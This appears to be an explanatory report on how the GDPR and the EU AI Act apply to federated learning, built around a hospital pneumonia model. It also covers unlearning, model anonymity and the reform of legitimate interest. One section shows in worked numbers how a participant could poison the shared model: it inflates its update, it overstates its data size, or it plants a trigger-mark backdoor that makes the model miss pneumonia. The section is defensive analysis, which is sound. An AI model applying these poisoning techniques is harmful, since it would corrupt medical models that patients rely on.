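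That person is too weak a test for a federation, whose participants all have the model and engineers who understand it. The ICO therefore wants organisations to consider what every party involved could do. The German hospital would ask at least three questions:

- Could the developer's engineers learn about a patient from the German updates over many rounds?
- Could the French or Spanish hospital do so from the shared model, which it receives in every round?
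- Could an outsider do so by sending X-rays to the finished product?

The ICO's *Federated learning* recommends secure aggregation or encryption to protect the updates, and differential privacy to protect the patients in the training set. The ICO cautions that differential privacy does not automatically make an output anonymous. The guidance covers only British law, and the ICO is reviewing it after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act.

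### Who is the controller?

In a 2018 case about a Facebook page, the Court of Justice held that a joint controller need not have access to the personal data. The developer can therefore still be a joint controller even though the X-rays stay in the hospitals. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, notes that technical discussions often imply instead that responsibility stays local because the data do.

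The French data-protection authority, CNIL, has applied the rule to federated learning. According to Dastra, a compliance software company, CNIL gives the example of developers who use the same federated protocol on data that each already controls. These developers can become joint controllers if they decide together on the purpose, the data and the protocol. Their contract does not bind CNIL, which can reclassify their roles based on the facts.

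In *Finterai*, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority reached a different result for a start-up that helps banks detect money laundering. It considered the banks controllers because they decide the purpose and means of the processing. The start-up is probably only a processor, since its task is to check the models for weaknesses and make sure they contain no personal data.

The American developer could end up in either position, depending on how the parties share out the decisions:

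| Arrangement | Hospitals | Developer | Server operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer helps set the goal, runs the server and keeps the model as a product | joint controllers | joint controller | the developer |
| The hospitals set the goal, own the model and pay the developer to train it | joint controllers | processor | the developer, on instructions |
| The hospitals and developer decide together and hire a university to run the server | joint controllers | joint controller | the university, as processor |

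The first arrangement fits the developer's plan best. In the second, the developer has fewer duties but cannot use the model for its own purposes without becoming a controller for that use. As a processor, it would also lose the argument that the updates are anonymous in its hands.

Joint controllers must agree who informs patients and who answers their requests, but a patient can turn to any of them. One of Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani's interviewees doubted that patients benefit from requiring a separate legal basis of a researcher who can't see the data and has little influence over its security. That objection is reasonable for a researcher who only sends queries, but weaker for a developer that chooses the model and sells it.

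The interviewees disagreed about who is the controller in such networks, and agreeing on the contracts took a long time. In one closed consortium, the lawyers' main difficulty was the central server rather than the hospitals' own systems. According to some of the literature that Brauneck and colleagues reviewed, each participant should also check every other participant's compliance before joining. Three hospitals could probably do this, but the 71 sites of the brain-tumour federation would have needed thousands of checks.

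### Does using federated learning count as compliance?

Federated learning helps with several GDPR principles, but it leaves others untouched and makes a few harder to meet. Lieftink, dos S Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes*, interviewed seven experts on federated learning and seven on the GDPR in April and May 2021, then discussed the results with five of them. The experts' views, principle by principle, were:

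| Principle | How federated learning helps | What worried the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | data holders approve each use | the model may memorise data |
| Data minimisation | only updates leave | – |
| Storage limitation | no central copy | – |
| Accuracy | records stay close to their source | nobody else can inspect them |
| Lawfulness, fairness, transparency | data holders keep more control | missing groups go unnoticed; models are hard to explain |
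| Integrity and confidentiality | no central store to break into | attacks on updates and models |
| Accountability | – | many parties share responsibility |

The interviews are useful for understanding the arguments, but they are not a legal assessment. Six of the seven GDPR experts had no experience of federated learning, and six of the seven federated-learning experts had no experience of the GDPR. Only a few interviewees mentioned memorisation, although it undermines the one point on which they all agreed. If the model has memorised some of the X-rays, the hospitals have not avoided creating a central copy of those images.

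Brauneck and colleagues make the strongest case for compliance, concluding that federated learning, secure multi-party computation (the family of methods that includes secure aggregation) and differential privacy together provide enough security to satisfy the GDPR in medical research. The claim is plausible for security, which is only one of the requirements. Encryption does not give a hospital an Article 9 exception or fulfil its duty to inform patients. The EDPS and the Spanish authority claim more modestly that federated learning can help a project show in its impact assessment that the processing is proportionate.

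*PoCoFL* (2026) is a framework for producing technical proof that participants followed agreed training rules. Such proof can support accountability, but it covers only the rules the participants chose and does not by itself make a project lawful.

Jacquemin objects to calling federated learning a privacy-enhancing technology. She argues that most of the protection comes from additions such as differential privacy, and that focusing on whether anybody can be identified overlooks harm to groups. For example, an insurer could use an anonymous model to charge everyone with a certain condition more. But an insurer could do the same with a model trained on pooled data, so the point about group harm is a criticism of the scope of data-protection law, not a reason to prefer pooling.

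Federated learning can lead participants to collect more data, because they normally all need the same fields. The Norwegian data protection authority noted that a bank with low-risk customers might have to gather information it would not otherwise need. It advised designing the system so that banks collect data only once they know they will use them.

### When the finished model is anonymous

The main European guidance on trained models is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish data-protection authority requested. The EDPB concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in mathematical form, and somebody may be able to extract it.

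A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that the controller or anybody else is reasonably likely to use:

1. somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
2. somebody obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

For a model to count as anonymous, the EDPB requires the remaining likelihood of obtaining personal data from it to be "insignificant" for every person in the training set. An average score from a membership attack is therefore poor evidence of anonymity. Some models can never meet this standard, such as one trained on recordings of a person's voice in order to imitate it.

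The EDPB tells regulators assessing whether a model is anonymous to examine how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether it limited overfitting or used differential privacy, the ratio of training data to parameters, and which attacks it tested. No single factor is decisive, and a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. A developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may breach the accountability principle, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

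For the pneumonia model, a small network trained with differential privacy would be much easier to defend than a large one trained on the same 10,000 images many times over. The EDPB also accepts that regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. Federated learning is at a disadvantage here because each hospital receives all the parameters in every round, whereas a developer that trained centrally could keep them on its own server and let the hospitals only send queries.

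### The Hamburg view

Hamburg's data-protection authority had taken a different position in a discussion paper of July 2024, arguing that language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, and in the authority's view none of those numbers refers to a particular person. It also considered the known extraction attacks too laborious to count as reasonably likely to be used. It concluded that storing a language model is not processing personal data, so people's rights apply to the model's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself.

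The EDPB in effect replies that encoded information can still relate to a person if software can recover it. Researchers have recovered names and contact details from language models, which supports the EDPB's view for at least some models. The two positions are closer in practice than they look, because a model can also pass the EDPB's test. However, Hamburg clears a whole type of model in advance, while the EDPB requires each developer to show that its own model passes. Hamburg's reasoning does not directly apply to the pneumonia model, because that model has no tokens and outputs a single probability.

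CNIL's July 2025 guidance focuses on the system around the model. According to MLex's *AI model providers get French privacy watchdog's views on GDPR applicability* (2025), CNIL suggests robust filters so that using a model does not involve processing personal data. A filter can protect patients when the public can reach a model only through a website, but not from someone who has a copy of the parameters. The EDPB wants regulators to consider such direct access as well.

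### Models trained unlawfully

If the French hospital trained on its 3,000 images without the required authorisation, the effect on the model would depend on what the model retains and who uses it. The EDPB considers three situations.

In the first scenario, the model contains personal data and the same controller goes on to use it. An order to delete the data would stop that use. Without such an order, the regulator decides case by case whether the original breach of the GDPR makes the later use unlawful too. If the controller relies on legitimate interest, the breach counts in the balancing test.

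In the second situation, another organisation uses the model, for example a hospital in Portugal that buys it. The buyer must take reasonable care to check that the developer trained the model lawfully, for example by asking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data-protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive.

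In the third, the developer has made the model anonymous, so the GDPR does not apply to running it and the original breach does not affect its use. Regulators can still fine the developer and act against the original processing, and merely claiming that the model is anonymous is not enough. This weakens the possible criticism that the approach rewards a developer for breaking the law first and anonymising afterwards.

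The EDPB left Article 9 and purpose compatibility out of its analysis. The omission of Article 9 is a large gap for hospitals, because the missing French authorisation would concern health data. National law can also be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian rule that prohibits using data processed in breach of data-protection law.

Regulators can impose a fine, suspend the processing or order the developer to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model. The measure must be proportionate, and the EDPB says regulators may take retraining into account. In this example, the developer could offer to retrain on the 7,000 German and Spanish images.

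### What a patient can ask for after training

A patient can demand erasure in certain cases, for example if they withdraw the consent the hospital relied on or show that it used the data unlawfully. If the hospital relies on legitimate interest or a public task, the patient can object to the use of their data for reasons specific to their situation. The GDPR limits both rights for research. For example, a hospital can refuse erasure that would seriously impair the research.

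A successful request can have different results for the training set, the medical record and the model. The hospital can easily remove an X-ray from the training set so that later rounds skip it, but it will usually have to keep the X-ray in the patient's medical record. Removing the image's influence from the model is much harder, and the patient can demand it only if the model still contains their personal data. In a federation, the hospital has to handle the request because the developer does not know which updates involved the patient.

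The EDPB suggests that developers relying on legitimate interest could offer more than the law requires. They could give people an unconditional opt-out before training, or let them report data that a model has memorised so that the developer can test ways of removing it. An opt-out before training is much easier to carry out, since the hospital only has to leave the image out.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

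Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular records from a trained model. Exact unlearning produces a model that the developer could have obtained without using those records. The simplest exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without them.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way in 2019. The developer splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. If the 10,000 X-rays form ten parts of 1,000, removing one patient means retraining one model on about 1,000 images. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. Ten patients chosen at random would on average affect

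10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

of the ten parts. Each model also learns from only 1,000 images, so this method gives up some of the benefit of having 10,000.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead. Suppose a "model" with one parameter, θ, predicts the average age of ten patients, which is 50. It minimises the sum of the squared differences between θ and each age. To remove a 70-year-old, the developer takes the gradient of that patient's loss, 2 × (50 − 70) = −40, and divides it by the curvature of the other nine patients' loss, which is 2 × 9 = 18:

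θ_new = 50 + (−40 / 18) ≈ 47.8

The other nine ages add up to 430, and 430 / 9 is also 47.8, so the single step is exact here. A neural network's loss is not such a simple curve, and calculating its curvature for millions of parameters is impractical, so the step leaves an error of unknown size.

Researchers therefore define success statistically. If A is the training procedure, U the removal procedure, D the full dataset and D₋ₓ the dataset without patient x, then for any set S of possible models

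P[U(A(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D₋ₓ) ∈ S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. This is almost the definition of differential privacy. A model trained with differential privacy for each patient therefore already meets it for one patient, without any removal step. The guarantee weakens as more patients leave. With ε = 1 per patient, it is only ε = 10 for a group of ten.

### Removing a record from a federation

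Exact removal is especially difficult in federated learning, because the French images also influence the German and Spanish hospitals' later updates. To remove one French patient's influence exactly, all three hospitals would have to go back to the last model from before that patient's image was used.

In 2021, Liu and colleagues proposed FedEraser, a shortcut for when a whole participant leaves. The server stores each hospital's updates during training. When the French hospital withdraws, the German and Spanish hospitals train briefly again, and the server uses their new updates for the direction of each step and their stored ones for its size. But a server that uses secure aggregation never has the separate updates, so the hospitals could not use both protections. The stored updates may also be personal data, which the project would have to justify keeping.

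Verifying removal is harder still. An auditor can run a membership attack and check that it does no better on the removed patient than on somebody who was never in the training set, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2021 that training with and without a given record can lead to the same parameters, so nobody can prove removal by inspecting the model alone. The auditor has to check the procedure, including the training logs and the list of files in each round. Removal can also expose the patient who left, because somebody with both the old and the new model can compare them to learn about that patient, and every hospital in a federation has both.

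### Orders to delete a model

The clearest orders to delete models come from the United States, under consumer-protection and children's privacy law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In both cases, one company held the data and the model. An order to delete the pneumonia model would have to cover the developer and all three hospitals, since each would have a full copy.

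## Can developers check data that they are not allowed to see?

Developers can check a good deal about records they never see if they know in advance what faults to look for. Unexpected faults and deliberate manipulation are much harder to find. This matters because a second EU law, the AI Act, makes developers responsible for the quality of their training data, and the easiest way to check data is to collect it in one place and look at it.

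### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act's data duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is, roughly, an organisation that develops a system and sells it under its own name, which here is the American developer. Software that reads X-rays for diagnosis is a medical device, and it counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A pneumonia detector probably needs such an assessment.

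The European Commission's *Article 10*, which includes the 2026 amendments, requires the provider to know where the data came from and why they were first collected, manage labelling and cleaning, look for biases that could harm people or discriminate against them, and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and they must reflect the setting in which the system will be used. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

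Recital 69 of the AI Act includes bringing algorithms to the data, as federated learning does, among the ways to protect privacy. This is "without prejudice" to the rules on data governance, so a federated project must still meet Article 10 in full. The developer can't use Article 10 to demand the X-rays, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged apart from special rules on bias detection and supervised test programmes.

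The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. This law is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR.

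If the developer launches its model before August 2028, the duties apply only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The rules for medical AI may change again. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which duties it will limit because product law already gives equal protection. A separate reform would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee approved its version of the reform in early December 2026. That version keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

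### Does federated learning make the AI Act harder to follow?

In *Federated Learning: a Tangible Solution for GDPR Compliance?* (MediaLaws, 2025), Bürgler argues that federated learning helps with GDPR compliance but complicates compliance with the AI Act, because the records stay where they are. This makes them easier to protect and trace, but the developer has to judge their quality and bias indirectly. Bürgler thinks the AI Act was written with central training in mind, and calls for a flexible interpretation or separate rules for federated projects.

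The argument is stronger for some duties than for others:

| Duty | What the hospitals can supply | What the developer may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data (Article 10) | their own documentation | very little |
| Labelling (Article 10) | a common written rule | whether radiologists followed it |
| Representative data (Article 10) | counts by age, sex, machine and diagnosis | differences nobody thought to count |
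| Detecting bias (Article 10) | errors in each group of patients | errors in very small groups |
| Logging events (Article 12) | logs from daily use | very little |
| Robustness (Article 15) | tests during and after training | which hospital caused a fault |

Article 10 of the AI Act allows several datasets to meet its requirements in combination, so the German hospital's 1,000 images need not represent Europe by themselves. The article also regulates how organisations manage data, without requiring the developer to hold the files. The developer could therefore have the hospitals do the checks under contract, though it would remain responsible for the result.

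The AI Act requires a written agreement between a provider and anyone who supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system. This arguably includes a hospital that trains the model. Since the 2026 amendment, breaches of this duty can lead to fines, so a hospital that refuses to document its labels could itself face legal risk.

### Checks that leave the records in place

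The hospitals can begin by agreeing on what the data should look like. *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers data quality and the properties a dataset needs for unbiased assessment. It can supply a common vocabulary, but it will not settle whether to label a possible pneumonia as pneumonia. To check whether the hospitals label such cases the same way, the developer could send the same 200 public X-rays to radiologists at all three and compare their verdicts. This would reveal differences between today's radiologists, though perhaps not between those who wrote the archived reports.

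Each hospital can also send summary statistics, such as the share of patients with pneumonia, the number of images from each machine and the average brightness. These would have revealed both the uneven rates of pneumonia and the inverted colours in the 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. But a developer who had not thought of inverted colours might never have asked for the average brightness.

For this reason, somebody should still look at the images. A member of staff at each hospital could examine 100 random ones. If a fault affects 5 per cent of the images, the chance of finding at least one example is

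1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

For a fault that affects 1 per cent, it is 63 per cent.

### Measuring errors by group without collecting the patients

In federated evaluation, each hospital runs the shared model on patients it held back from training and sends only the totals. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the model misses pneumonia in women over 70, and the hospitals report these invented results:

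| Hospital | Women over 70 with pneumonia | Cases the model found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 15 | 12 | 80 per cent |
| France | 50 | 40 | 80 per cent |
| Spain | 100 | 70 | 70 per cent |
| Together | 165 | 122 | 74 per cent |

If the developer adds the counts, the combined figure is exactly what pooled records would give. Averaging the three percentages would give 77% instead.

Hospitals cannot add up AUCs in the same way, because the AUC compares pairs of patients and no hospital can compare its patients with another's. Scoring each hospital separately can be an advantage, because it avoids the inflation that Zech and colleagues found in their pooled score.

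These checks are less reliable for small groups. The German result is based on 15 women, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 93 per cent. Totals this small can also reveal something about individual patients. Bürgler describes PrivFairFL, a method that computes group results under encryption and adds noise for differential privacy. With ε = 1, the noise on one count is typically about 1.4 patients, or 9 percentage points for the 15 German women. If the hospitals add the noise once, to the total for all 165, it is less than one point.

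Once the hospitals find a gap, they can change the training to narrow it. In agnostic federated learning, the model minimises the worst loss at any participant instead of the average. In the earlier example with two hospitals, the losses were 4θ² and (θ − 1)², and the average was lowest at θ = 0.2. The worst loss is lowest where the two are equal:

4θ² = (θ − 1)², so θ = 1/3

Hospital B's loss falls from 0.64 to 0.44, while hospital A's rises from 0.16 to 0.44. This protects a hospital whose patients are unusual, but not a group that makes up a small share of the patients at every hospital. Bürgler notes that it also does not correct biased data.

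Federated evaluation covers only hospitals that helped to train the model, so the developer also needs an external test. A hospital in Poland could run the finished model on its own patients and return the totals without sharing any X-rays. The 2026 amendment also allows providers of medical AI to test it in real-world conditions before launch, subject to safeguards and to the device rules. External tests are the best available check on the whole process because they can reveal a bad result even when nobody knows which data caused it.

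### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Checking whether the model works equally well across ethnic groups requires knowing the patients' ethnicity, which is special-category data. The AI Act has always allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The 2026 amendment moved this rule from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers (organisations that use a system) and to providers of other AI systems and models. The extension does not require them to look for bias.

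The conditions are strict. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control who can see them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends. Other parties must not receive or gain access to the data.

That last condition suits federated evaluation much better than pooling. Read strictly, it would prevent the Spanish hospital from sending patients' ethnicity to the developer, even to check for bias. But the hospital could calculate the model's error rates by ethnic group itself and send totals that identify nobody. As a user of the finished model, it could now rely on Article 4a for this. Whether it could do so during training, before anyone uses the model, is less clear. The rule covers only bias detection and correction, so it would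 not generally permit the developer to train on health data.

### How one hospital can distort the shared model

A hospital can damage the model by accident, for example by uploading images with inverted colours, or on purpose, which engineers call poisoning. Article 15 requires measures against poisoning where appropriate, and the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya mentions manipulated training data and manipulated pre-trained components. A manipulated model update doesn't fit neatly into either category, but ignoring it would be unwise because the article also requires resilience to errors and faults.

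In the earlier example of secure aggregation, the hospitals' weighted changes to one parameter were −0.02, +0.03 and +0.12, which add up to 0.13. Suppose somebody in Germany wants the parameter to fall by 1 instead. The German hospital has a weight of only 0.1, but it can send a change of −11.5 in place of −0.2:

0.1 × (−11.5) + 0.03 + 0.12 = −1.00

Plain averaging therefore lets even the smallest participant move the model as far as it likes. A participant could also overstate how much data it has. If the German hospital claimed to have 100,000 images, its weight in the average would rise from 10 to 92 per cent.

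A server that receives the separate updates can easily detect that −11.5 is out of line with +0.1 and +0.2. It could discard the outlier or use the median, +0.1, instead of the average. *Federated Forensics* (Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a design for federated learning between police forces, describes such methods as the usual response. With only three hospitals, however, they can also suppress honest differences. If the honest updates are −0.2, +0.1 and +0.2, the median is also +0.1, so the German patients barely influence the result, although the developer wanted their images because they were different.

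Secure aggregation hides which update is the outlier. With the same random numbers as before, the server receives 6.63 from Germany, 2.78 from France and −10.41 from Spain. The sum, −1.00, looks suspicious, but the German value looks no stranger than the others. The server could repeat the round without Germany, get 0.15 and subtract it from −1.00, but that would reveal the German update, which the protocol was meant to hide.

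Withanage and colleagues describe this as a conflict between privacy and traceability. They think it remains dormant in healthcare because no outsider has an interest in disputing one institution's contribution. That may soon change, because once the high-risk duties apply, an assessor examining the pneumonia model could well ask which hospital caused a fault.

The developer can also test the shared model on public X-rays after each round and stop if its performance drops. Bürgler cites an estimate that computers waiting for such tests use about 31 per cent of a project's power, so testing every few rounds may be a sensible compromise. A careful attacker might still avoid detection by teaching the model to miss pneumonia only in images with a particular mark, which would hardly change the average score.

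### Proving that a run followed the agreed rules

*PoCoFL*, the October 2026 framework from the previous section, relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

Each hospital first commits to its data with a kind of sealed digital receipt, so it cannot swap the data later without detection. It then sends its update with a proof that its locally trained model reaches an agreed loss on the committed data and that its claimed number of images is correct. The server proves that it combined the recorded updates with the right weights. An auditor can repeat these checks later without access to any patient's record.

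The researchers tested the loss rule on handwritten digits divided among 100 simulated participants. In two rounds, a fifth of them sent a model that always answered "0". After 100 rounds, the shared model was 49.4 per cent accurate with the rule and 33.1 per cent without it, both very low for this easy task. The researchers applied the rule directly in these runs, without generating the proofs.

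In a separate test on a powerful server, a participant needed about 80 seconds per round to produce a proof for the loss rule and up to 640 seconds for more complicated rules, while checking a proof took less than four seconds. This would suit a regulator, who would only have to check the proofs, but each loss proof covered only four images of 28 by 28 pixels. A proof of the German hospital's loss on 1,000 X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels would have to cover 16,000 times as many pixels. In practice, the hospital would have to use small samples until the proofs needed much less computation.

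The version that checks the loss also shows each update to the server, which brings back the risk of reconstruction. Another version encrypts the updates and takes each participant only 2.5 seconds, but it checks little more than the size of the updates. A size limit would stop the change of −11.5 but not smaller harmful changes repeated over many rounds.

The proofs also do not show that the data are genuine or representative. If a hospital had labelled every healthy chest as pneumonia and every ill one as healthy, its model could still fit those labels well and pass the loss rule. The researchers suggest registering each dataset when a hospital joins, which would prevent later substitutions but would not catch errors already in the data. They also acknowledge that a proof alone does not make a deployment lawful.

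## Can companies pool personal data without consent, and will the law change?

Companies in the EU can already train AI on personal data without consent if they pass a three-part test for legitimate interest. A reform under negotiation would write this into the GDPR. It would make little difference to the three hospitals, because it would not cover health data that developers collect on purpose. It matters far more to companies such as Meta, which train on their users' posts or on text copied from websites.

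### The test for legitimate interest

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest became final on 10 November, two years after the first draft. To rely on this legal basis, a controller must meet three conditions, and must assess and document them before it starts processing. The EDPB warns against treating legitimate interest as a last resort or choosing it because it looks less demanding than the other legal bases.

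The controller, or somebody else, must have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real at the time. Collecting posts in case they prove useful for a future model would not meet this test. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of a legitimate interest. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors.

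The processing must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the controller's aim just as well. The tennis association had trouble meeting this test because it could have told its members beforehand and asked their permission. An AI developer has to consider whether fewer posts, licensed text or synthetic examples would be enough.

Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the controller's interest. The balance depends on how sensitive the data are, what could happen to people, whether they could reasonably expect the use, and what the controller does to protect them. Processing data on a large scale counts against a company. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice doubted that Meta's wish to improve its product could override users' rights, given how much data it collected about them.

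### Copying data from the web

Web scraping, the automatic collection of large amounts of material from websites, makes the last condition hardest to meet because the people concerned often do not know it is happening. A social network can notify its users and offer them a form, but a company that copies a million web pages has no contact details for most of the people mentioned on them.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft dated 7 July 2026, apply to private organisations that scrape for themselves or hire someone to do it. The EDPB accepts that legitimate interest is the usual basis and requires the same three conditions. A scraper may not have to inform people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

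Much of the draft concerns limiting what the scraper collects. Before collecting anything, the scraper could consider synthetic data, set precise collection criteria, and exclude websites that typically contain certain kinds of data or that clearly object to scraping. Afterwards, it could filter out strings with a recognisable form, such as telephone numbers, and replace or pseudonymise some of the remaining data. The EDPB also recommends using reliable sources and dating each item to keep the data accurate, since personal information that was correct in 2019 may now be wrong.

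Scraping can fail the legitimate-interest test outright. The French, Italian and Dutch authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from the web to build a search tool for the police, and all three rejected legitimate interest as its legal basis. Clearview's product existed to identify people, whereas a language model's developer can argue that it has no interest in any particular person. That helps when the developer's interests are weighed against those of the people in the data, although the model may still memorise information about some of them.

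### Meta and its users' posts

The best-known European dispute concerns Meta's plan to start training on its European users' Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. Meta paused the plan after a request from the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises it for the whole EU because its European headquarters are in Dublin. The Irish authority then asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models, which came out in December 2024.

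In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not on private messages or the accounts of under-18s. It notified users and let them object through a form without giving reasons. Training on the posts began at the end of May, about six weeks after the announcement.

Meta's main argument was that a model for Europeans needs to learn European dialects, local knowledge, and the way people in different countries joke. This is a claim about generalisation under distribution shift, similar to the case for adding German X-rays to a Spanish training set. The argument is much stronger for Estonian, which about a million people speak, than for English, since Meta already had enormous amounts of English data. It therefore supports collecting some posts in every language better than it supports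 collecting every public post.

The privacy group noyb, founded in Vienna by the lawyer Max Schrems, replied that Meta could ask for consent. noyb argued that even if only a tenth of Meta's European users agreed, the company would have enough text to learn the languages. It also pointed out that rival developers without a social network had built better models. That is awkward for Meta, but it shows only that other data can produce a good model, and those rivals had also scraped the web without consent. People who agree to training may also write differently from people who refuse, though this bias probably matters less for learning grammar than it would for detecting pneumonia.

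A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found that Meta had a legitimate aim and no equally effective but milder way to achieve it, since training takes very large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. In the balancing, the court gave weight to several facts:

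- the posts were already public, and search engines could find them
- Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses
- users could object, or make their posts private

The court accepted that the data would include information about children and about people who had never joined Facebook. Those people received no notification, so the right to object is much less useful to them.

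The Cologne court's treatment of sensitive data was the most contestable part of its ruling. In the 2023 case, the Court of Justice had held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the Article 9 ban. The Cologne judges, borrowing from an earlier ruling on search engines, reasoned that for information about third parties, such as a post mentioning a neighbour's cancer, the ban took effect only once the person concerned asked for removal. But a developer cannot remove the neighbour's illness from a trained model as easily as a search engine can delete a link.

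The Hamburg data-protection authority had been preparing its own urgent measures but dropped them after the judgment. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig refused a Dutch foundation's similar request because the matter was no longer urgent, without deciding whether the training was lawful. Both were urgent proceedings, and the Cologne court had only a few days to examine the facts. The rulings let Meta continue, but another court could decide differently after a full trial.

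### A year of drafts

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to end such disputes. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the conditions: necessity, the balancing test, data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object. Article 9(2)(k) would have made an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set even though the developer tried to keep them out. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, define scientific research more broadly, and give itself the power to set criteria for pseudonymisation.

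In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. The two bodies also saw no need for a special article on AI, since companies could already rely on legitimate interest.

The member governments' drafts then changed repeatedly. Cyprus chaired the Council in the first half of 2026 and Ireland in the second.

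| Date (2026) | What happened to the AI rule |
|---|---|
| 20 February | The first Council draft drops the new definition of personal data but keeps the AI article |
| 15 April | The second draft rejects the AI article |
| 21 May | Wording on AI and legitimate interest returns |
| September | A leaked Irish draft contains a new Article 88bis |
| 21 October | The governments agree their position, with Article 88bis |

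The first draft also dropped the Commission's definition of research and its powers over pseudonymisation. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, welcomed both changes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the April rejection, but the wording returned about five weeks later. *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported it in the draft of 21 May. The return therefore began under Cyprus's Council presidency, though the Irish version attracted public attention. In June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the American law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complained that what remained of the reform had largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. The May wording was probably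 a recital, and Article 88bis moved it into the binding provisions.

The dispute over deleting the article was partly symbolic. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* noted that deletion could be seen as preserving the existing position, since companies could still have relied on legitimate interest.

### What the governments agreed in October

According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Article 88bis of the agreed text lets a controller process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

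The right to object under Article 21 is weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed. A person has to give reasons that relate to their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that override them. The proposed right would require no reasons and allow no refusal. Meta's 2025 objection form already required no reasons, and the Cologne court counted the chance to object in Meta's favour. A company that replaced such a form with the legal minimum would lose less data to objections but make its balancing harder to defend.

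The exception for sensitive data covers only residual data that a company did not set out to collect. The company must delete any it finds or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the May draft excluded data that people type into an AI system as prompts. That draft also gave re-engineering the model as an example of disproportionate effort.

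Developers want this exception because no realistic filter removes every sensitive post. Suppose a company scrapes 10 million posts, of which 1 per cent, or 100,000, reveal something about somebody's health or beliefs. A filter that catches 95 per cent of them still leaves 5,000, which under the 2023 ruling could make the whole collection unlawful. If the filter also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless posts, the company loses 198,000 of those. A stricter filter would leave fewer sensitive posts but discard more harmless ones.

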